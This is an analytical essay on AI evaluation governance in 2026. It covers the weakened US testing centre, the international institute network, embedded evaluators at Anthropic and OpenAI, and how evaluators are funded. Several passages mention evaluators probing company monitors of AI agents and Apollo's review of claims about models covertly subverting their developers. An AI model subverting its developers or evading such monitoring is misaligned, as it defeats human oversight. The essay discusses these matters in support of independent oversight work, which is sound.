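The lack of advice on agents is surprising, because the network had tested them a year earlier and agents caused the security incidents of 2026. The document also does not cover how to interpret results or how to test how likely a model is to misbehave, as opposed to what it can do. Members chose automated tests because new evaluators will probably start with them, and AISI says that agents come next. Still, an evaluator who followed every recommendation would learn how to measure a model's knowledge accurately but not how to judge whether the model is safe to release.

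In its first common guidance, NAAIMES refers readers to a NIST document, AI 800-2, at almost every stage, and to a joint paper by the British and American institutes on analysing test records. The guidance therefore relies heavily on work by the American member, which was then in more trouble than any other.

### How the American centre weakened

CAISI lost two directors in 2026. In April the White House asked Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign after four days in the job. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* gives his ties to Anthropic as the reason. The administration was in a dispute with the company, which had refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* says only that some officials thought the dispute was behind the decision.

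Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). The head of NIST then became CAISI's acting director while still running NIST, a much larger institute.

Between these two departures, the administration stopped the centre's public work. President Trump had just signed an executive order that asked developers to submit new models for voluntary review. Hindustan Times reports that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISSI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government implemented the order. The White House also had the centre take down an announcement that the centre would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. A national-security memo from the same period named security officials in its section on AI threats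 but left out CAISSI. The centre continued to test models and advise other agencies.

The instruction sounded temporary, but the centre had still not resumed publishing in November.

CAISSI also had little money for its task. Mint's *AI oversight* puts UK AISI's annual budget at about £66 million, roughly eight times CAISSI's $10 million. If anything, the comparison understates the problem, because most of the companies whose models need testing are based in the United States. But CAISSI can borrow expertise from the rest of NIST and from American security agencies, so its own budget doesn't reflect everything the US government could spend on testing.

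In October, the Singapore broadcaster CNA carried a report from the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A senior Commerce Department official said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to manage CAISSI jointly with him. If this is right, the White House gained a say in running the centre in about April, well before the plan to move staff.

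The reports do not establish that CAISSI has formally changed hands. The arrangement was still informal in November, and the White House did not answer ABC News' specific questions about the centre.

### Less independence or more influence

Critics of the move worry about who will control the findings. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told ABC News that she hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, sees a wider shift in which the administration treats model safety as a national security matter. He argues that this gives officials more discretion and more reason for secrecy, and pushes aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

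The halt in publication is good evidence for this view because it happened months before the plan to move staff became public. An evaluator that needs permission to publish cannot be fully independent, even if it tests honestly. But the reports include no claim that anyone changed a result or ordered CAISSI to pass an unsafe model. The public can no longer check the findings, though this does not show that they are wrong.

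The argument for the move is that a small office deep inside the Commerce Department had little power to begin with. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the department showed why CAISI's leadership needed to be closer to decisions about AI. Others hope that the centre will gain prominence and perhaps money. Being closer to the president's advisers should also help evaluators quickly alert someone with authority when they find a dangerous capability.

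OpenAI also called for CAISSI to have more resources and responsibilities, but did not ask for closer White House control. OpenAI has an interest here, because CAISSI tests its models. Analysts cited by Hindustan Times say companies could struggle to plan releases if they thought national-security officials might hold a model back. A familiar civilian tester may worry them less. Still, the comparison with Britain suggests that CAISSI does need more money.

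So far there is more evidence of lost independence than of new influence. According to ABC News, CAISSI's budget was still the same in November, and the reports give no example of the centre changing a decision about a model because of its new position, though that could come later. Both readings may also be correct, with officials listening to the centre more while the public hears less from it. Foreign institutes would gain little from this, because they can use a published assessment but not advice that CAISSI gives privately in the White House.

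### Did the United States withdraw from joint testing?

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, claims that the network has weakened because the United States "withdrew from joint testing commitments". He concludes that the network's coordinating role is increasingly nominal. His source is a 2025 statement by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, about the British institute's change of name. That is an odd source for a claim about the American institute, and Rost cites no American announcement of a withdrawal.

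The report on the July 2025 exercise lists nine participants, and the United States is not among them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* also says that the United States did not take part. Its role in the February 2025 exercise is less clear. The same paper counts 29 institute records over three exercises, which would be the total if all ten members joined the first two and nine joined the third. But the report on the multilingual part of the February exercise names only nine participants, again without the United States. The American institute may have worked only on the cybersecurity part, which would be consistent with both documents.

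The United States did not withdraw from a commitment when it missed the joint testing exercise, because the network's mission statement committed nobody to joint tests. It also stayed in the network. According to NIST, CAISI hosted the network's San Diego meeting five months after the exercise, and said in February 2026 that it would keep promoting American interests in the network's discussions. NIST has an obvious reason to describe its own agency as a leader, and hosting a meeting takes less effort than running a test in nine languages, but a government that had abandoned the network would be unlikely to have hosted its meeting.

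The United States helped lead the first joint test, may have joined part of the second, and missed the third, but it remained a member throughout. Rost's broader point about coordination is also partly right. The network has published no joint test since July 2025, which supports his point, though the July 2026 guidance is evidence against it.

The American institute missed the third exercise nine months before the White House removed Burns, so the turmoil of 2026 cannot have caused its absence. The administration's 2025 shift in emphasis from safety to innovation is a more plausible cause, but nobody involved seems to have confirmed it.

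### What the weakening changed for the other members

The clearest loss is the published assessments. Before June 2026, an institute in Tokyo or Ottawa could compare its own result for a model with an American one and investigate any difference. It can no longer do this with new models unless CAISSI shares its work privately. The repeated changes of director presumably made cooperation harder too, since each new director had to learn who the partners were and what the last one had promised them.

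The July guidance mostly shows what the Americans contributed while their centre was in better condition, since NIST had already released AI 800-2 for public comment by February, before the trouble began. It is therefore weak evidence that the network does well enough without a healthy American member. The planned work on agents will be a better test. If it draws on new American research, the technical staff will have kept cooperating despite the trouble at higher levels. If it relies mainly on British and Singaporean work, the network will have lost one of its main sources of ideas, even though the US will still be a member.

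The autumn dispute over UK AISI's access to American models began in Washington but outside CAISSI, and CAISSI's lack of a director did not cause it. A stronger CAISSI might have argued for its British partner, but it might still have lost. The dispute is better evidence of how much the network depends on American policy than of what happens when one institute is weak.

### Britain, Canada and the middle powers

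Some members meanwhile made closer arrangements with one another. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then the UK technology secretary, said that Britain would work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Foreign interest had grown after UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos that month and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses. Kendall said that many countries wanted to learn from the institute's work.

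She spoke in the same month as Burns's removal but did not present the policy as a reply to it. She said nobody should take it as a weakening of Britain's relationship with the United States. Britain has strong reasons to protect that relationship. American companies make the leading models that UK AISI tests, and Reuters notes that five American firms control about 70% of the world's computing power for AI.

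In October Britain and Canada renewed an agreement they first made in May 2024. The text, printed in The St Kitts Nevis Observer, covers common security standards, information sharing and technical cooperation. The two governments will hold regular exchanges on new capabilities and evaluation methods, and explore exchanging staff and coordinating some evaluations. Sensitive reports may go through the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

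An agreement between two governments can do things that a network of ten cannot. Britain would hesitate to send details of a newly discovered software vulnerability to nine other institutes with different security rules, but it already has secure channels to Canada. A few researchers who have worked in both institutes could also do more to develop common methods than another conference would. But the commitments are as weak as the network's, because the two governments agreed to "exploring" coordinated evaluations rather than running them.

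The agreement is also a poor substitute for an American partner. Neither government can order OpenAI or Anthropic to provide a model, and even the confidential channel is not independent of the United States, which belongs to the Five Eyes. CAISSI's decline may have made the partnership more valuable, but it cannot be the only reason for the renewal, since the partnership dates from 2024.

*Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?*, published in October 2026 by Chatham House, the London foreign-affairs institute, argues that Britain could strengthen its position by coordinating middle powers while also taking a leading role in AI security. It also notes that Britain did not sign a joint statement, led by Norway and Finland, in which twenty countries and the EU called for measures to control frontier models. Australia, Canada and Singapore were among the signatories.

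Britain, which coordinates the International Network, thus stayed out of a statement that at least four other members supported. This need not harm the network's technical work, because the network avoids policy questions. Britain may have wanted to protect its relations with Washington, though that is a guess. Its absence suggests that the countries it hopes to lead will sometimes act without it. Chatham House describes the statement as only a call to action, but considers it a promising sign that middle powers are building the means to coordinate.

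Britain can offer these countries money and skill. On 24 October the government announced another £120 million for UK AISI, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. CAISSI would need more than ten years at its present budget to receive as much. The gap will make Britain even more important to the smaller institutes, some of which may come to rely on its software and training. If a later British government cut the budget, those institutes would face the problem CAISSI's partners have now, probably in a worse form.

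Money does not secure access to models or bring the largest AI powers into an agreement. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (December 2026) argues that Britain can use its coming presidency of the G20 group of large economies to press for global safeguards, but that it needs both the United States and China. China belongs to the G20 but not to the International Network, so on this view Britain will have to do some of its most important work outside the network it coordinates.

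## Independent evaluators working inside AI companies

While CAISSI's assessments stay unpublished, outsiders learn about the leading American models mostly from the companies, the British institute and private evaluators. Until 2026, private evaluators usually worked from outside the companies, sending questions to a model over the internet and reporting what it could do. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that evaluators learn little this way about how a company uses its most capable models in its own research, or who watches those models.

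Suppose a company uses software to monitor its internal AI agents and flag suspicious actions. An outside tester might discover that the model can hide what it is doing. But the tester would have to see the monitoring system and talk to the people who run it to learn whether the software covers every agent and whether anyone reads the flags on weekends. An embedded evaluator can do this because it works inside the company, with continuing access to systems and staff. Banks, nuclear plants and meat producers already have inspectors on their premises.

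METR made the first attempt to place an independent evaluator inside an AI company in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents. The evaluator found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic did not know about. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, worked at OpenAI on the Hugging Face break-in and on a separate review of OpenAI's monitoring. These projects were short and involved few people. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to an ongoing arrangement, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The terms that followed in October and November differed considerably.

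### From selection to publication

AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists qualities the company looks for, including expertise in testing frontier models and owning no equity in the company under evaluation. These criteria are reasonable, but Anthropic decides who meets them.

The two sides then agree on what the evaluator will examine, for how long and under what security rules. Companies worry that an evaluator will see trade secrets and later work for a rival. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators, limiting what they can take away, and making them wait before joining a competitor. OpenAI's security rules were strict in the summer. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, OpenAI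 had people accompany both on site, and the devices it lent them never left the building.

An evaluator working inside a company can learn from its systems, documents and people. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators get the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, and that the company give a reason whenever it refuses a request. Interviews are important because what people do may differ from the written procedure. For example, an engineer might mention that the team skips a check when a deadline is close.

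The evaluator writes a report, the company checks it for confidential information, and some version becomes public. The agreement determines how much of the report is published. After the summer review, OpenAI received 61 pages, while METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so.

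Some findings are too urgent to leave for a report. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators take serious or unresolved concerns to the company's board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. If that fails, they want evaluators to eventually be able to go to a government body. Without such a route, an evaluator who finds an urgent problem can only tell the staff responsible for it, who may not act.

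Both companies admit evaluators voluntarily, so either could in practice end an arrangement by not renewing it. An evaluator can also leave, but if either side ended the arrangement, the company would lose some credibility and the evaluator would lose all its access.

### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's terms

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can redact parts of their reports. Those in the highest tier, so far only METR, have similar publication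 rights and also get employee-like access.

OpenAI announced its first phase on 16 November, with four assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms at length. Apollo Research will examine four OpenAI claims about subversion, meaning a model covertly working against its developer's intentions. The claims are that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that people could detect the reasoning behind it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes what Apollo can see and whom it can meet.

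The table compares Apollo's terms with METR's at Anthropic. The point about Anthropic's staff comes from the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*.

| | METR at Anthropic (announced October 2026) | Apollo Research at OpenAI (announced November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Length | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months |
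| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about subversion |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, with office space and company hardware | Relevant code, data and training results, and saved versions of agreed models, for agreed periods |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Material that OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
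| Staff | Management has encouraged employees to work directly with METR | Employees whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others |
| Publication | No company veto over findings | Two reports with Apollo's own conclusions |
| Redactions | Narrowly defined; METR can question them in public without revealing the content | Confidential evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable; Apollo can explain the effect |

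Apollo is also subject to an attestation rule, under which it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an approved engineer says that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. Apollo could look for the gap in the logs and report that. If no log exists, it has to ask OpenAI for a statement, and if OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule addresses a fair concern by protecting OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company a say over whether Apollo can publish facts that left no written record.

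METR has better terms at Anthropic than Apollo has at OpenAI, but Anthropic is not more open in every case. SecureBio, a bottom-tier evaluator at Anthropic, needs the company's approval to publish, while Apollo does not need OpenAI's. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review.

METR, another of OpenAI's assessors, will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within that run. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle on another review of OpenAI's monitoring. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as their developer intends.

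Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but the public will learn less from Goodfire's work than from an assessment written for outsiders.

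Several safety researchers think the programme falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

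Von Arx is right about the promise, since hardly any employee has to work without the company's messaging system and with a list of approved colleagues. Mowshowitz agrees but is glad the programme exists, because nobody forced OpenAI to create it and the assessors are credible. Apollo calls its own pilot a first step towards broader access, but Apollo will still see training records and unreleased models that an outside tester would not.

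### Who controls the findings

In September Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the talks who said that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI privately wanted strict control over what evaluators published. One of them said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

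Anthropic told Reuters that this was not an accurate description of all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

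Some of what the anonymous sources said is consistent with terms that are now public. Anthropic's lowest tier requires approval, as the company told Reuters. OpenAI's description of its standard practice is harder to reconcile with the summer review, in which METR and Redwood could not disclose redactions on their own. Apollo's right to explain redactions is therefore an improvement on the terms of that review.

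Trade secrets can be a legitimate reason for a company to remove details from an evaluator's report, but they are also a convenient excuse. The details of a training method could help a competitor build a better model, and might also be the best evidence that the method teaches models to deceive. Even if a company removes those details in good faith to protect its business, readers lose that evidence.

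A company can also control a report in less direct ways than redaction. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI altered the structure, tone and emphasis of the Hugging Face report and removed non-public data. The researchers, who were in the best position to know, said their main findings did not change. But emphasis affects what a busy official takes from a report. Full editorial control would help an evaluator who objects to a change of tone, while a right to dispute redactions would not.

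### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

Korbak and Balesni linked their dismissals to contact with outside evaluators. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces posts in which Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally that he was fired for how he communicated with METR. He said the company gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He also said that talking to METR was his job, and that he believed the real reason was his warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said the company told him he was speaking too much to outside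 safety organisations. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

Wang did not describe her own case the same way, but she warned remaining staff that they could lose their jobs for working closely with outside safety groups.

OpenAI rejected all this, saying that the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes the *Wall Street Journal*, whose sources said the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went beyond this but did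 not publicly give details.

Nobody outside the company can settle the matter on this evidence. OpenAI may have a good case but be unable to publish it without revealing more confidential information. Or the researchers may have done what their jobs required, only for managers to decide later that they had gone too far. In both accounts, people disagreed about what employees could tell outsiders, so the lack of a clear rule was probably part of the problem.

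The dismissals could discourage informants whichever account is true. An engineer who sees the company's contact with METR escorted out of the building will think carefully before mentioning the skipped check. Critics of OpenAI's list of approved staff tend to overlook that it makes the people on it harder to punish for talking, because they have permission. But the list also lets the company choose who talks to evaluators, and an employee with something awkward to report may not be on it.

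Korbak and Balesni both feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR about six weeks later, so the worst outcome they feared did not happen.

### The company as the centre

In practice, each company acts as the central body for its own evaluators. It admits them, which a separate central body would do in a network that had one. It also assigns much of their work, as OpenAI did when it gave its four assessors different subjects. The company gives evaluators confidential information and makes the first decision on what they can publish. If METR and Anthropic disagree about a redaction, METR can complain publicly but has no third party to appeal to.

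An AI company is an unusual centre for an oversight network because the evaluators' task is to find fault with it. A hospital that leads a group of clinics has some interest in the clinics doing well, whereas an AI company has an interest in appearing safe and may or may not want its evaluators to be thorough.

It also increases the risk of shared blind spots. Apollo and METR will both look for signs of misbehaviour in OpenAI's models, but each will rely partly on records that OpenAI kept and chose to provide. If the company never logged a certain kind of action, both could miss it. Where their subjects don't overlap, only one evaluator is looking, so there is little benefit in having several.

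There is good evidence against taking this reading too far. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI speeding up research and development. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the sample size and framing of a staff survey and said the results were little evidence about the overall level of risk. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than any other evaluator had. One case does not prove that criticism is always safe, but an evaluator under Anthropic's control is very unlikely to have published that review.

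METR also works at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so the two groups overlap. Somebody who has found a weakness in one company's monitoring knows where to look in another's, even if confidentiality prevents them from saying where the idea came from. Reuters reports that the parties discussed barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. This would reduce leaks, but it would also remove one of the few links between the groups. If the bar applied to whole organisations instead of individuals, METR would have to choose between the two companies.

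Evaluators have some bargaining power too, because a company that wants outsiders to believe an assessment needs an assessor they already trust. METR therefore has much more bargaining power than an unknown newcomer. On 14 October it publicly proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day, but the talks had started earlier, so the proposal probably did not cause the agreement.

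The company is therefore the central body for access, scope and the handling of secrets, but not for methods or judgement, at least where the evaluator has a reputation to protect. If a company withdrew, its evaluators would survive as organisations, but no other member of the network could restore their access.

### What the AI Evaluator Forum can do

The AI Evaluator Forum is the obvious candidate for a joint body, although its chair is head of governance at Transluce, which is now one of OpenAI's assessors. The Forum's standard, AEF-1, defines terms for credible evaluations. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, points to early adoption by Transluce, METR and SecureBio, all of which are evaluators. Developers must also accept a standard on access, because evaluators cannot grant themselves access.

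More than 100 people signed the letter at publication, among them the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They signed as individuals, so the list does not show which organisations belong to the Forum. They set out five minimum conditions:

1. Evaluators should be independent of the company, keep full editorial control, and disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. They should have no other significant business with the company and accept no payment that depends on their findings.
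2. Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where their conclusions differ.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, access and findings. They should be able to speak freely to the company's board, and redactions should have a time limit and protect only a few interests, such as security and privacy.
4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators over reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions, and evaluators' funding should be secure enough to survive them.
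5. Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff. The exception is sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

METR's arrangement with Anthropic nearly meets the fifth condition, but Anthropic also withholds its model architecture. OpenAI's programme is clearly further from meeting it, because it limits evaluators to approved contacts and gives them no access to Slack. OpenAI does fairly well on the second condition because it has brought in four organisations with different skills, but the condition also requires that they be free to compare their conclusions publicly.

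Accenture will be a test of the first condition. Its specialist AI business, Faculty, will evaluate Anthropic's models, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in building evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture may do excellent work, but it also earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has more reason than a small non-profit to want people to feel comfortable using these models.

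The conditions protect evaluators from retaliation but not the employees who talk to them, a gap that the October dismissals made obvious. The signatories wrote the list before the dismissals became public, and they said it was not comprehensive. A company could fully meet the fourth condition and still frighten off everyone an evaluator might want to interview.

If a company refuses the conditions, the Forum cannot fine it, inspect it or force it to give evaluators access. The Forum can publish a comparison of each company's terms with the five conditions, which would be inexpensive and would help journalists and investors. Its members could also agree to turn down work on worse terms. This would hurt a company that needed a trusted evaluator, provided that nearly all members kept to the agreement.

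OpenAI's first phase suggests how hard that would be. METR and Transluce, two of the three early adopters of AEF-1, signed up with OpenAI two months after the letter, for a programme that does not meet all its conditions. They had sensible reasons to accept, since if METR had refused, OpenAI might have found a less demanding assessor, or nobody might have examined the training run. Partial access is better than none for each evaluator, even though they might all get better terms by holding out together. The Forum would have more influence if governments or insurers required its standard, because a company could not then avoid the conditions by choosing another assessor.

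### METR's social ties

The more both companies rely on METR, the more its independence matters. The writer SE Gyges has criticised METR's social ties and staffing. One such tie dates from METR's beginnings as a project of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that received about $1.5 million in grants recommended by the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2022. Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive at the time, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic and the sister of its chief executive.

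A family connection at a former funder does not show that anyone influenced a finding, and METR's critical review in May is evidence against the idea that it goes easy on Anthropic. A subtler worry is that people who have worked together for years and read the same authors may agree about which dangers deserve attention, and so overlook the same ones. This need not favour the companies. An evaluator who is very worried about losing control of AI might be hard on a company's monitoring and pay little attention to its effects on teenagers.

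METR discloses a fair amount about itself. Tom's Hardware reports that it takes no funding from AI companies, and METR has said that its report on Anthropic will describe the scope, the access and other limitations. It has also warned people not to assume that it officially oversees every laboratory and that it would tell them if something were badly wrong. These disclosures cover money and access, which are easier to describe than friendships. In its letter, the Forum asks evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest in general, but it too emphasizes money, giving ownership, business dealings and payment as examples.

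Excluding everyone with friends at the companies would be impractical, because the field is small and many qualified people have studied or worked together. Evaluators could instead disclose close personal ties within a project team and keep the people who have them out of the final judgement. Disclosure alone cannot fix shared assumptions, but using several organisations with different backgrounds would help.

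### How much assurance these arrangements give

The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) proposed by Brundage and colleagues indicate how far a reader should trust an audit. At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a view of risk across the whole company. At AAL-3, the auditor takes still less for granted. At AAL-4, the auditor can rule out that the company has deceived it in any way that matters. Brundage and colleagues think that frontier developers should start at AAL-1 and that the leading ones should soon aim for AAL-2.

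SecureBio's review of one chapter in a company report belongs at AAL-1. Apollo's project probably belongs near the top of AAL-1. Apollo will see far more than most outside testers, but it will examine particular claims about particular models, and the attestation rule makes some findings depend on OpenAI's word.

METR's arrangement with Anthropic has the best chance of reaching AAL-2. METR has broad access, can examine practices and incidents as well as models, and does not need permission to publish. How much METR uses these rights will matter more than the terms themselves. Six people cannot check everything in a large company, and a report that covered only one system would give little assurance about the rest.

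None of these arrangements comes near AAL-4. Employee-like access does not rule out deception, because companies can also hide things from their employees. An evaluator can ask for any document it knows about, but a manager could hide a failed test by leaving it out of the shared records.

Findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when those conditions change. Apollo's conclusions will apply to specified models over a specified period, and OpenAI may replace those models soon after the four months end. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment with a detailed public report at least every quarter. METR's ongoing presence at Anthropic would make this possible, as long as Anthropic lets METR stay.

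## Who pays the evaluators and the central body

METR takes no payment from Anthropic, but it needs Anthropic's models, hardware and goodwill to work there. Most oversight organisations depend on somebody, usually whoever pays their staff. Organisation theorists call this resource dependence, meaning the influence a funder or supplier gains over an organisation that cannot easily replace it.

*The External Control of Organizations* (Pfeffer and Salancik, 1978) argues that an organization depends more on a supplier when the resource is important, when the supplier is free to decide who gets it, and when there are few other suppliers. An evaluator that gets 80% of its income from one foundation depends on it heavily. If the foundation supplies only 10%, or has signed a binding five-year agreement, the evaluator can risk displeasing it.

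A funder can influence an organisation without threatening it. A director whose grant comes up for renewal in March will hesitate to publish an awkward report in February, perhaps without noticing. Whether a funder has ever interfered is therefore a poor test of independence. It is more useful to ask who could stop paying, how soon, and what the organisation would have to do to keep the money.

### Six ways to pay

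| Source of money | Who can withdraw it | How fast | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluated company | The company | At the end of a project, or sooner if the contract allows | Reports the client can live with |
| Membership fees | Each member separately | Usually at the yearly renewal | Services that paying members can see and use |
| Donations | Each donor | When a grant ends, often after one to three years | Work that donors understand and think important |
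| One government contract | One agency, or the politicians above it | At renewal, sometimes with a few months' notice | Meeting the contract's terms and avoiding political trouble |
| Compulsory levy | The legislature, or a regulator that sets the rate | Slowly, because it usually takes a formal decision or a new law | Doing what the law requires and keeping lawmakers content |
| Pooled fund | The contributors, or the board that runs the fund | When the contributors' commitments run out | Whatever the fund's rules measure |

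These are typical cases, but contracts vary. For example, a company that has paid three years in advance has less influence than a donor who decides every quarter whether to keep giving.

Having the evaluated company pay its evaluators creates the most obvious conflict of interest, but it is quick to arrange, and the funding grows with the amount of work. Anthropic chose this arrangement for Accenture's evaluators. It said it was paying them directly because the work was important and urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources (CNBC, 2026). Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, a non-profit that promotes government-licensed evaluators, told CNBC that evaluators who rely on the laboratories for revenue would have an incentive to start "rubber-stamping stuff".

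Government contracts and grants avoid that conflict but can end for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work. The CVE register of software flaws relies on a government contract, and much of the medical-review network Cochrane has relied on grants. CAISSI's $10 million a year likewise depends on one government's priorities.

A levy is much harder for any single payer to escape, which is why the US audit regulator can criticise the firms it inspects with little risk to its funding. But the payers share a reason to lobby for a lower rate, and a body with an assured income may have little incentive to work quickly.

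A pooled fund protects evaluators less well if contributions are voluntary and one company supplies half the money, because that company can still threaten to leave. If the contributors choose the evaluators, an evaluator known for harsh reports may also get less work, even though no individual company pays it.

### An experiment with polluting factories

The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from a two-year experiment run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the water and air, and sends a report to the factory and the regulator.

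The factories chose and paid their own auditors. Safeguards on paper included a limit of three consecutive years with the same firm, and auditors could lose their licence for false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory would have cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

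The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a new system and left 240 under the old one as a comparison group. The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, then about $900, which covered the cost of the measurements and a modest profit.
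3. Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some comparison factories without warning the auditors. The repeat readings showed that auditors under the old system had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For particulates, a form of air pollution, auditors reported 93% of factories as compliant, but 59% of the repeat readings were over the limit. Auditors also tended to report numbers just below the limit, perhaps because a factory that barely passes attracts less attention than one with a suspiciously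 clean record.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Some cheating probably continued, since 39% of the auditors' particulate readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the factories where the pool paid them, so better auditors cannot explain the improvement.

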